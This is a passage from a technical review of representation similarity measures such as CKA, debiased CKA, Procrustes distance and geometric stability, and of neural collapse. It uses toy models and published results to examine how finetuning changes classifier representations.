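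$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_S\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

where $\mu_S$ is the mean of *S* and the base representation is centered.

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 for an even split and shrinks with the group that stays. The fraction compares the squared distance of that group's mean from the overall mean with the average squared distance of all points. These two are easier to understand together, because their product is the share of the base model's variance that lies between the two groups. The last factor is the square root of the effective dimension, a count of how many directions carry the variance. Davari and colleagues use the participation ratio,

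$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. It is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance, and 100 if 100 directions carry equal amounts.

The theorem applies to the two-cluster model because, after centering, moving one cluster by *c* is the same as moving both by *c*/2 in opposite directions. The split is even, so the first factor is 1. With *a* = 1, the squared distance from the mean is 1 for either centroid and averages 101 over all points. The variance is 2 in one direction and 1 in the other 99, which gives an effective dimension of 101²/103 = 99.04. The limit is therefore (1/101) × √99.04 = 0.0985. The formula for the model gives the same limit, since it tends to *a*²/√((*a*² + 1)² + 99) = 1/√103 = 0.0985 as *b* grows.

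CKA approaches this limit because it ignores scale. When the gap is far larger than the noise, the finetuned cloud is effectively two points, so CKA compares the base model with only a two-way split. That split accounted for about 1% of the base model's variance. Complete neural collapse, in which every input shrinks onto its centroid, produces the same two points and the same CKA of 0.0985.

Meanwhile, the classifier that splits the inputs at zero on the first axis stops making errors as the gap grows. In a corollary by Davari and colleagues, one of two linearly separable groups moves parallel to the boundary between them. The same boundary separates the groups with the same margins, and the limit still holds because it doesn't depend on the direction of movement. In the two-cluster model, this would mean shifting one cluster along the second axis. A classifier that reads only the first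 neuron would give each input the same answer as before, while CKA fell to 0.0985.

They illustrate this with 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes with sides of length 1 and centers 1.1 apart. When they moved one cube in a random direction, CKA quickly fell below 0.2. They also recorded an image classifier's last hidden layer on 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When they shifted a class in a direction that crossed no boundary, CKA fell close to 0, although a single linear classifier still got more than 90% of the images right both before and after the shift. In further experiments, they trained networks to reach chosen CKA values with little loss of accuracy.

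The separation ratio makes it less surprising that a fairly small movement of the cube has such an effect, a result that surprised Davari and colleagues. The within-cluster spread of each cube is about 9.1, so the two cubes start with a ratio of only 0.12. CKA should drop below 0.2 once the cube has moved about 11 units, and by then the ratio has risen tenfold, to 1.2. The distances between the points have changed a great deal, so the fall in CKA is appropriate, but it would be a mistake to read it as a loss of function. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* also warns that linear CKA describes global geometry and is not a proxy for linear separability.

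Under the theorem, CKA can also stay high when clusters move far apart. If *a* starts at 10 instead of 1, the base model already has a separation ratio of 2, and the limit is 100/√10,300 = 0.985. A tenfold increase in the gap gives a CKA of 0.21 when the ratio goes from 0.2 to 2, but a CKA of 0.987 when it goes from 2 to 20. Separation lowers CKA mainly when finetuning turns a minor split into the dominant one.

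A single outlier can have the same effect as a cluster. Another corollary by Davari and colleagues applies the theorem to one point out of *n*, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/(*n* − 1). They argue that the other factors are small in practice because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. This doesn't seem right, since shrinking all the activations reduces the fraction's numerator and denominator equally. For a typical point the fraction is about 1, and the limit is about √$d_{\mathrm{eff}}$/(*n* − 1). With 10,000 inputs in the two-cluster model, that is still only 0.001.

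However, in the same model, the point has to move about 400 units to halve CKA, which is about 40 times a typical point's distance from the center. Davari and colleagues also needed relatively large distances when they moved one image. The 400-unit movement lowers the separation ratio by only about 7%, because the outlier affects one average over thousands of points, whereas CKA squares the variance that it adds.

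Distorting all the distances between inputs while keeping their order can also lower CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that every input then keeps the same nearest neighbors, but CKA can come close to 0. In the extreme case, all the distances become almost equal, which is possible for *n* inputs when the layer has at least *n* − 1 dimensions. CKA is then about √($d_{\mathrm{eff}}$/(*n* − 1)), where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of the base model. For 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 10, this is 0.10.

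Strong noise in a very wide layer also makes the distances almost equal. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a bound of the same form for two representations that are identical except for irrelevant noise in one of them. The signal may still be available to a later layer even though the CKA score is low.

### Rearrangements that leave the ratio unchanged

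The separation ratio averages over clusters and over their members, so it stays the same when clusters, or members within a cluster, only swap positions. Suppose a model places film reviews with one, two, three and four stars in four tight clusters at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Finetuning moves these clusters to 1, 3, 0 and 2. The clusters still occupy the same four positions, so the mean distance between centroids is still 1.67, and the within-cluster spread is also unchanged.

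The ratings are no longer in order, though. A threshold at 1.5 separated the two lower ratings from the two higher ones in the base model, but no single threshold does after finetuning. CKA captures this loss of order. In one dimension, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions before and after finetuning. The centered centroids are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 before and −0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 after, and their products add up to 0.75 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.75 = 0, so CKA is 0 for the centroids. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its points keep their offsets from the centroid, CKA is 0.00006.

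The other separation measures from the four-point example would also fail to detect the rearrangement, because they average over clusters. Listing the distance between each pair of clusters would reveal it. For instance, the distance between the one-star and two-star clusters has risen from 1 to 2, and the distance between the one-star and four-star clusters has fallen from 3 to 1.

Finetuning can also rearrange inputs within their clusters. In the two-cluster model with *a* = 1, suppose finetuning leaves the centroids in place but replaces each input's noise with a new, independent draw. The ratio stays at 0.2. But an input's old position now predicts only the cluster of its new one, so any other information the noise carried, such as a review's length or topic, is lost. The cross-covariance matrix has a single nonzero entry, *a*² = 1, and CKA is 1/103 ≈ 0.01.

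This result again depends on how well separated the clusters are. With *a* = 10, CKA is 10,000/10,300 = 0.97 even though every position within the clusters is new. The direction between the clusters dominates the score, as the unrelated direction did earlier. In a finetuned classifier with well separated classes, a high CKA is therefore weak evidence that the model has preserved the differences among inputs of the same class.

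The score of 0.01 also assumes unlimited data. With 1,000 inputs, ordinary CKA would be about 0.10, and with 200 it would be about 0.34. Much of this increase comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables. An input's dot product with itself is large in both models, regardless of the rest of the arrangement, so the two diagonals match and raise the correlation.

Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance level. If a researcher randomly shuffles which input in one model goes with which in the other, the expected CKA is

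$$\frac{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}(X)\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}(Y)}}{n-1}$$

For 1,000 inputs from the two-cluster model, the effective dimension of the sample is about 90, so the chance level is about 0.09.

Debiased CKA corrects for this by using unbiased estimates of the quantities in the formula. Shi and colleagues show that its expected value under shuffling is 0, with typical deviations of √(2/(*n*(*n* − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs, so the score can be negative. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* uses debiased CKA because, in its data, adding noise to the representations raised ordinary CKA but left the debiased score roughly unchanged.

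### Changes that neither measure registers

Mean shifts, rotations and uniform scaling do not change the separation ratio or linear CKA, because both measures depend only on the distances between inputs, up to a common factor. Shi and colleagues state this for linear CKA. It also holds for the separation ratio because the centroid distances and the within-cluster spread can both be computed from the squared distances between points.

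Conversely, if CKA is exactly 1, finetuning has changed all the distances by the same factor, so the separation ratio stays the same whichever labeling is used. A CKA of 0.996 does not guarantee this, as shown above.

These changes can still matter to the network. In the two-cluster model with *a* = 1, a classifier that splits the inputs at zero on the first axis is 84% accurate. A mean shift of 2 along that axis moves the centroids to 3 and 1, both on the same side of the threshold, so accuracy falls to 58% even though the clusters are just as easy to separate as before. A quarter turn that swaps the first two axes reduces accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Uniform scaling doesn't affect this classifier, but scaling up the last hidden layer would usually make a model's predicted probabilities more extreme.

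Whether such a change affects the output depends on whether finetuning also adjusted the later layers to match. Neither measure can be used to determine this, since neither uses the later layers. A simple check is to train a probe on the base model's representations and apply it to the finetuned model's representations without retraining.

Uneven stretching, by contrast, changes the ratios between distances. If finetuning multiplies one neuron unrelated to the labels by 10, the separation ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and CKA falls to 0.20. A later layer could undo the stretch, and it does not affect the classifier on the first axis. But *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that batch normalization, a standard operation that rescales each neuron separately, is an invertible linear map that does change a network's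 behavior. It is not clear that a similarity measure should ignore such a map.

The table lists the responses. Each row starts from the two-cluster model with *a* = 1, 100 dimensions and unlimited data, unless otherwise noted.

| Change to the representations | Separation ratio | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to every input | unchanged | 1 |
| Rotation or reflection | unchanged | 1 |
| Uniform scaling | unchanged | 1 |
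| Gap between clusters tripled | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Gap tripled, with an unrelated direction of variance 100 | 0.14 to 0.42 | 0.996 |
| Gap grows without limit | grows without limit | falls to 0.0985 |
| Gap grows without limit, starting from *a* = 10 | grows without limit | falls to 0.985 |
| One cluster shifted without limit, parallel to the boundary | grows without limit | falls to 0.0985 |
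| Every input shrinks onto its centroid | grows without limit | falls to 0.0985 |
| One unrelated neuron multiplied by 10 | 0.2 to 0.14 | 0.20 |
| One input in 10,000 moved by 400 units | 0.2 to 0.19 | about 0.5 |
| Noise within clusters redrawn | unchanged | 0.01 |
| Noise within clusters redrawn, with *a* = 10 | unchanged | 0.97 |
| Four tight clusters on a line moved from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 0, 2 | unchanged | near 0 |

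## Tests of similarity measures against model behaviour

Calculation can show that CKA misses some changes and exaggerates others, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed checking similarity measures against how networks behave. A good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's behavior (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

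### Deleted directions and new random seeds

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the representations of BERT base, a text model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the representations vary along them. The researchers deleted a layer's components one at a time, starting with the one with the least variation. As they did this, they trained linear probes to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews.

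The study used the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds as the threshold for a noticeable change. A measure detects the damage once it gives a distance above this threshold. In the last layer, the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
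| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. CKA did worst by some margin. Its value did not exceed the distance between seeds until only about 23 of the 768 components were left.

The definition of CKA explains why. If the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, keeping only the largest *k* components gives

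$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

When a representation is compared with a copy that keeps only its largest principal components, linear CKA is the square root of the fraction of the summed squared variances that the copy retains. The corresponding similarity for Procrustes distance, once both clouds have the same overall size, uses the variances without squaring them. If the variances of 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest 23 hold only 52% of the variance but 97% of the sum of squares. Keeping only those 23 gives a CKA of 0.987 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.72. Ding and colleagues give essentially this explanation for CKA's insensitivity to removing the smaller components.

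Projection-weighted CCA, the most sensitive of the three measures, failed the specificity test. Ding and colleagues compared layers within and between BERT models pretrained from different seeds. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers 4 and 7 of the same model. By Procrustes distance, they were closer together than two layers of the same model only when those layers were at least four or five apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that changing the seed mostly adds noise to the minor components, which CCA may weight too heavily. That weighting also makes CCA more sensitive to their removal.

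### Ranking the measures

Both tests assume that a new seed makes no real difference, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced them with a procedure that uses measured behavior throughout:

- Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or random seed.
- Choose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
- For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
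- Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The correlation is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger difference in accuracy and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| What varies | Behavior | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT layer and seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
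| Deleted components and seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Finetuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network layer and seed | Probe, 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | |
| Image network layer and seed | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | |
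| Image network seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | |

(The blank cells are cases with fewer inputs than neurons, where CCA doesn't work.)

The row on finetuning seeds is the most relevant here. It uses 100 copies of one BERT model, finetuned on the same sentence pairs but with different seeds. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary pairs, but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. All three measures correlated with this variation to some extent, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary pairs. CKA had the weakest correlation, and the differences between the measures were statistically significant at most layers. However, the test compares finetuned models with each other, not with the original BERT model, and a correlation of 0.57 leaves much of the variation unexplained.

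The table also supports CKA, which came first in all four tests that varied layer depth. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA matches layers across seeds far more reliably than CCA. No measure won every test. Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but its average was only slightly higher than CKA's on the language tests (0.58 against 0.56) and very slightly lower on the image tests. None of the measures was much use for either text or images on the last kind of test, where the networks differed only in their seeds.

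Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *ReSi*, a benchmark with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four start from a known difference, such as whether a network was trained on partly random labels, and check whether a measure recovers it. Again, no measure was best across all the tests and types of data, so researchers have to choose one based on the kind of change that matters for their study.

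### Networks trained to reach a chosen CKA

Davari and colleagues changed a network's CKA values while keeping its behavior roughly fixed. They worked with the CKA map, a table of the scores between every pair of layers in a network. Researchers often use these maps to compare architectures.

They took a trained image classifier and trained it further with a two-part loss. The first part penalized outputs that differed from the original network's, and the second penalized differences between the network's current CKA map and a target map. They reduced the weight on the second part whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, and increased it otherwise.

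The original classifier was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. A version trained to make all its layers similar to each other reached 85.5%, and one trained to make them all dissimilar reached 85.4%. When the dot product in CKA was replaced with a similarity that decays with distance, the lowest accuracy was 84.3%. Other versions had CKA maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a sword, and all were at least 85.3% accurate.

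This makes some earlier findings look less secure. Other researchers had found that many of the later layers in very wide or deep networks have high CKA with each other, a pattern called block structure, and had drawn conclusions from it about how such networks learn. Davari and colleagues removed the blocks from networks two, four and five times the usual width by training them toward the CKA map of a normal-width network. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. They also produced high CKA between the first and last layers of a well-trained network, layers that earlier studies had found to be dissimilar.

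In the version with all layers alike, training had achieved this by moving a group of points from a single class away from all the other points. This was much as in the paper's theorem about moving a subset of points, although nothing in the loss required it.

CKA can also be high when behavior differs greatly. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. Their early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, but the filters (the small patterns these layers respond to) looked very different, and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

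I would be wrong to infer from these experiments that CKA and behavior usually come apart.

Ordinary finetuning doesn't optimise for any particular CKA value, and Davari and colleagues note that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. Accuracy on one test set measures only part of a model's behaviour. The finetuned BERT models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely on misleading ones.

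### Similar outputs from different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly the same output probabilities without having similar representations. They compare the probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result applies to models that score each possible output by the dot product of the input's representation with a vector for that output, then convert the scores into probabilities, as most language models and classifiers do.

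Two models can arrange their hidden representations differently and still produce nearly identical outputs. Suppose model A places the inputs of four equally common classes in tight clusters around a circle, a quarter turn apart, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The output vector for each class points toward its cluster. Model B does the same in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. If the vectors are long enough that the correct class scores 10, the two neighboring classes score 0 and the opposite one scores −10, so both models give the correct class a probability of 99.99%. Their outputs differ only in which wrong class is least likely, and every wrong class has a probability below 0.005%.

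The divergence between the two models is about 0.0005, yet their CKA is 0.5. Lengthening the vectors brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing CKA. CCA doesn't match the two representations exactly either, because no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Finetuning may therefore rearrange a model's classes while barely changing its answers. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions and prove that models close by that distance have similar representations.

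### When there are too few inputs

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* uses random numbers to demonstrate how far the chance level of ordinary CKA can rise. It compares a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that have the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. None of them have anything in common, but CKA rises steadily with the number of columns. For *n* inputs and layers of *p* and *q* neurons, an approximation that the paper cites for random data can be written as

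$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{q}\right)}}$$

This gives 0.07 with 10 columns, 0.50 with 1,024 columns and 0.71 with 250,000 columns. With 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons in both layers, it gives 0.95 for pure noise.

Real activations are correlated, so their effective dimension is far lower than the number of neurons, and so is the chance level. But effective dimension varies between layers, so if CKA between a base model and its finetuned version falls from layer to layer, part of the fall may come from changes in the chance level.

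Debiased CKA removes this bias by leaving out the diagonals of the two similarity tables. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the tables of dot products for the two models with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. An unbiased estimate of the quantity in CKA's numerator is

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

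and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The first term multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, as before. The other two do the work of centering without bringing the diagonals back. Song and colleagues derived the estimator in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted a version of it in an update to their paper. The score stayed near 0 for the random matrices at every size.

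In the same paper, ordinary CKA between an image network and magnetic recordings of brain activity was the same whether the recordings were matched to the right images or shuffled. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases, so the apparent similarity was entirely due to bias. The same check is easy to run in a finetuning study by shuffling the rows of one matrix. However, debiasing does not make CKA more sensitive to low-variance directions.

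### Geometric stability

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes Shesha, a measure that describes one model at a time. Shesha randomly splits a layer's neurons into two halves and uses each half separately to compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs. It then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and averages this correlation over 30 random splits. A value near 1 means the two halves arrange the inputs in much the same way.

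Stability can be near 0 when CKA is near 1. The two halves of a matrix of independent random numbers have nothing in common, so its stability is about 0, but CKA between that matrix and a copy with a little added noise is still 0.98. Stability also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the representations can change it, while CKA between the original and rotated representations stays at 1. Raju considers this dependence on axes useful when individual neurons matter, as in pruning, but not otherwise.

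The rank correlation between stability and CKA was −0.01 across 2,463 combinations of data, encoder and transformation. But the correlation varied with the transformation. It was about 0.9 when Raju projected the representations onto random directions and −0.47 when he kept only the top principal components, so the overall figure doesn't show that stability and CKA are independent.

In a more informative experiment, Raju trained image classifiers with sharpness-aware minimization and varied one setting, the search radius. At each step, this method looks for the weights with the highest loss within that radius of the current ones and uses the gradient there. A radius of 0 is ordinary training. He ran 15 seeds per radius and used debiased CKA to compare each result with ordinary training. The class separation ratio in the table is his own measure, and larger values mean better-separated classes.

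| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy | CKA | Stability | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 94.9% | 1 | 0.806 | 3.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.1% | 0.949 | 0.831 | 2.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 0.938 | 0.872 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 95.5% | 0.925 | 0.851 | 2.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 77.0% | 1 | 0.805 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.1% | 0.772 | 0.805 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 77.5% | 0.777 | 0.806 | 1.43 |
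| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 78.1% | 0.765 | 0.822 | 1.38 |

Class separation fell on both datasets while accuracy rose slightly, so lower separation doesn't necessarily mean a worse classifier. On CIFAR-10, stability rose and then dipped. On CIFAR-100, CKA dropped to 0.77 at the smallest radius, where little else had changed, and then stayed level while separation kept falling. The drop in CKA probably has more to do with training taking a different path than with the size of the radius, but confirming this would need a control.

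Comparing two ordinary runs with different seeds would show how much of the effect any small disturbance produces. These networks were also trained from scratch, not finetuned.

### Does stability detect drift better than CKA?

An early version of Raju's paper claimed that stability is nearly twice as sensitive to structural drift as CKA is. The newest version drops this claim and presents stability as a complement to similarity measures. Raju now makes the claim in *The Geometric Canary* (2026), but the evidence there is weaker than it sounds.

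The drift score in that paper is 1 minus the rank correlation between the distances among inputs in one model and the distances among the same inputs in the other. It differs from stability as defined above because it compares two models, as CKA does, and does not split neurons.

*The Geometric Canary* compares 23 pairs of language models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The drift score averaged 25.1%, about twice the 12.8% average for 1 minus CKA. The two measures use different scales, so the larger number doesn't make the drift score a better detector. The paper partly attributes the gap to CKA's invariance to rotation, but that can't be right, because the drift score depends on distances between inputs, which rotation also leaves unchanged. CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions, which the paper also mentions, is a more plausible reason.

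The three measures perform much more similarly when compared with behavior. Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and correlated each measure with the loss of accuracy. The correlations were 0.927 for the drift score, 0.935 for Procrustes distance and 0.937 for CKA. In a separate test with small LoRA changes, he measured how well each measure distinguished drift from no drift, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The drift score reached 0.990, Procrustes distance 0.988 and CKA 0.987.

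The drift score crossed a 5% alarm threshold before CKA in 19 of the 26 models, and at the same noise level in the other seven. Since the drift score gives higher values for the same noise, a somewhat lower threshold for CKA would remove much of this difference. Using the same threshold also affects the paper's criticism of Procrustes distance, which raised false alarms in 44% of the cases where accuracy had barely fallen, compared with 7.3% each for CKA and the drift score. For small amounts of noise, Procrustes distance grows roughly in proportion to the noise, whereas 1 minus CKA grows with its square, so a single threshold can't compare them fairly.

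*The Geometric Canary* also tests separation measures against behavior. Raju pushed sentence embeddings along the direction that distinguishes positive from negative reviews and recorded how far a classifier's accuracy fell. Across 35 models, the rank correlation with this drop in accuracy was 0.89 for a Fisher ratio, 0.88 for the silhouette score, and 0.96 for a version of stability that uses the labels, but only 0.10 for stability computed without labels.

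## Image and text classifiers before and after finetuning

A classifier's training labels define its clusters, so measures of separation have a clear meaning both before and after finetuning. Most studies that compared the two stages date from 2021 to 2024 and used image networks and text models far smaller than current language models. Many of the findings that researchers now test on larger models came from these studies.

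### How classes collapse during training

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers got every training image right. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class's images collapsed toward their centroid, and the centroids became evenly spaced, so that three would form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. By then the network was in effect assigning each input to the class with the nearest centroid.

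Li and colleagues note in their work on transfer learning that later studies found this neural collapse with many architectures, datasets and loss functions. One likely reason is that the usual training loss never quite reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by making more confident predictions, either by moving the classes further apart or by clustering each class more tightly.

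Galanti and colleagues asked whether a network that has collapsed its training classes also forms tight clusters for classes it has never seen. This matters because people often reuse a network by freezing it and training only a small classifier on top. (Nothing inside the network changes, so this is transfer without finetuning.) Their argument uses CDNV, which divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between centroids, and has three steps:

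1. If CDNV is small on the training images, it is probably small on new images of the same classes, given enough images per class.
2. If it is small for the training classes, it is probably small for new classes too. The proof treats each class as a single data point and assumes that the old and new classes are random draws from the same pool. The allowance for error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training classes.
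3. If it is small for the new classes, a nearest-centroid classifier makes few mistakes, even when it has only a few images to estimate each centroid from.

For the third step, they prove that with *k* new classes and *n* examples of each, the expected error is at most

$$16(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where *V* is the CDNV between classes. With five classes and five examples of each, this comes to 76.8*V*. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so the formula guarantees something better only if *V* is about 0.01 or less, which corresponds to a separation ratio of nearly 10.

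Classifiers can do well with far less separation. A nearest-centroid classifier would almost never confuse the two clusters in 4,096 dimensions with a separation ratio of 0.16, but their CDNV is 41, so the formula gives no guarantee. Galanti and colleagues also prove a tighter limit on the error for clusters that spread equally in all directions. In this case, that limit is 16% when there are many examples.

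The second step is the weakest because it requires a minimum distance between the centroids of every pair of classes, which they admit they cannot guarantee. In a follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) acknowledge that the earlier analysis relied on assumptions that may be hard to justify in practice. Their new proof transfers the classification error, rather than the collapse itself, from old classes to new ones. It avoids those assumptions, but they describe its bounds as typically loose.

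The experiments in the original paper are probably better evidence than the proofs. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and tested them on tasks with five new classes. Training on more classes lowered the CDNV of the new classes and improved accuracy. It also raised the CDNV of the training classes, because more classes are harder to learn.

Except on a dataset of handwritten characters, the new classes remained clearly less collapsed than the training classes. The networks still did reasonably well, and with five images per class, the best version was 74.7% accurate on new classes of photographs, compared with 20% for guessing. The directional CDNV that Luthra and colleagues proposed in 2026 offers an explanation, since much of the spread that ordinary CDNV counts may lie in directions that don't affect the classifier.

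### Collapse on old data and on new data

Li and colleagues measured collapse separately on a network's original training data and on data from a new task. They trained versions of ResNet50, a common image network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, altering the images by a different amount for each version. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on top for each new task.

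NC1 is the measure of collapse that ignores spread in directions where the centroids don't differ. Networks with lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 images were more accurate on CIFAR-10 and three other tasks, and the relation was nearly linear. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in publicly available networks and across the layers of a single network, where the layers with the lowest NC1 gave the best accuracy regardless of depth.

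However, the correlation was weaker when NC1 and accuracy were measured on the same dataset. NC1 on CIFAR-10 probably reflects, in part, the general quality of the network, since we would expect a stronger correlation within the same dataset if collapse on a task's data made the network good at that task.

On the data the networks had learned from, the relation was reversed. Networks that were less collapsed on CIFAR-100 did better on CIFAR-10 until NC1 reached about 1, after which the relation no longer held. In another experiment it still held above 2, so researchers can't safely aim for a particular value. Li and colleagues suggest that a high NC1 can come from rich variation within classes, which helps transfer, or from poor separation between classes, which doesn't. A network with random weights has a high NC1 because it separates classes poorly.

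This agrees with Galanti and colleagues' experiments, where the networks with the least collapsed training classes had the most collapsed new classes. Tight clusters are a good sign on the new task's data but may not be on the old data.

Li and colleagues also finetuned the whole network, starting from a public ResNet50. The table compares the finetuned network with the frozen base model, whose accuracy is measured with a linear classifier. NC1 is computed on each task's training images.

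| Task | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, finetuned | NC1, base model | NC1, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 95.3% | 1.81 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.4% | 79.6% | 18.40 | 0.06 |
| Aircraft models | 44.8% | 83.5% | 19.84 | 0.25 |
| Textures | 68.9% | 75.2% | 3.54 | 0.25 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 90.9% | 86.3% | 1.49 | 0.12 |

Finetuning greatly reduced NC1 in every case, but it made the network less accurate on the breeds. A milder method, which finetuned one block of layers and also fed that block's output directly to the classifier, reached 92.1% accuracy with an NC1 of 0.39. Li and colleagues conjecture that collapsing the training data as far as possible gives the best accuracy, but their results for ResNet50 on breeds don't support this. They found that full finetuning tends to overfit when there are few training images. The classes can then be very tight on the training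 images but less tight on new ones.

### Why tighter classes can hurt another task

A network that learns to tell dogs from cats has no reason to preserve the differences between breeds, which a later task may need.

In the toy example of four film reviews, separating the reviews by tone lowered the separation ratio for length, because the gap between favorable and unfavorable reviews counts as spread when the reviews are labeled by length. If the reviews collapsed completely by tone, all the favorable ones would be at one point and all the unfavorable ones at another, and no classifier could recover a review's length from that layer.

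Partial collapse isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose every favorable review moves halfway toward the centroid of the favorable reviews. The long and short reviews are now half as far apart, but each group is also half as spread out, so the separation ratio between them stays the same. Distinctions within a class become harder to detect if training shrinks them more than it shrinks the other variation, or if they become too small to tell apart from noise.

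Collapse is usually strongest in the last hidden layer, so an earlier layer may be better for a different task. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested this by training linear classifiers on the layers of frozen image networks. The images used to train the classifiers, such as photographs with added noise, differed systematically from those each network had learned from.

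For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last one on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points. For vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.3 points on three datasets. Uselis and Oh suggest that neural collapse may be why last-layer representations are hard to reuse. If so, its effect depends heavily on the architecture. Their results also limit the conclusions that can be drawn from earlier studies of the last layer alone, since a distinction that has faded there may still be clear a few layers earlier.

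### CLIP models finetuned on ImageNet

CLIP models learn from images and their captions. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. A CLIP model can therefore classify images without finetuning, by comparing an image's vector with those of captions such as "an image of a lion."

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared such models with versions finetuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. CKA between corresponding layers of the two versions often dropped sharply at the last layer. The finetuned models typically had half the ER of the originals.

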